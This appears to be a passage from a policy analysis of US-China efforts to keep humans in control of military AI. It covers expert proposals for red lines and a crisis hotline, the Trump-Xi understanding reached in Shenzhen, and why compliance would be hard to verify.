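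Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had just published more specific ideas, from an American and a Chinese perspective, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. They are rules about using AI and communicating in a crisis, so neither side would learn from them what the other is training.

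A hotline suits rivals who don't want to open their data centres, because each side decides what to report. It avoids most of the trade-off between transparency and security but gives little assurance, since silence may mean that nothing happened or that one side chose not to call. The Straits Times notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In mid-November, VOA (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the AI channel was not yet operational and that communication still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials.

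Analysts disagree about what the US-China dialogue should aim for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for agreements that would place some constraints on AI in both countries. It objects that this would treat the dialogue as an arms-control negotiation, and argues that even a joint definition of red lines is more than the next phase can deliver. The public record so far supports Brookings' lower expectation.

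Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, is less specific. It said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the statements from Bessent and Xinhua don't confirm that wording.

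TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person has to do. Monitoring would be very hard in any case, because an attack that an officer approved can look the same from outside as one that software launched alone, and the evidence that distinguishes them is inside military command systems. On Vaynman and Volpe's two scales, this rule does worse than a limit on training. The two leaders could agree to it quickly because it doesn't oblige either of them to show anything.

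The surrounding politics have not made inspections more likely. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the wider Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He and Xi are expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
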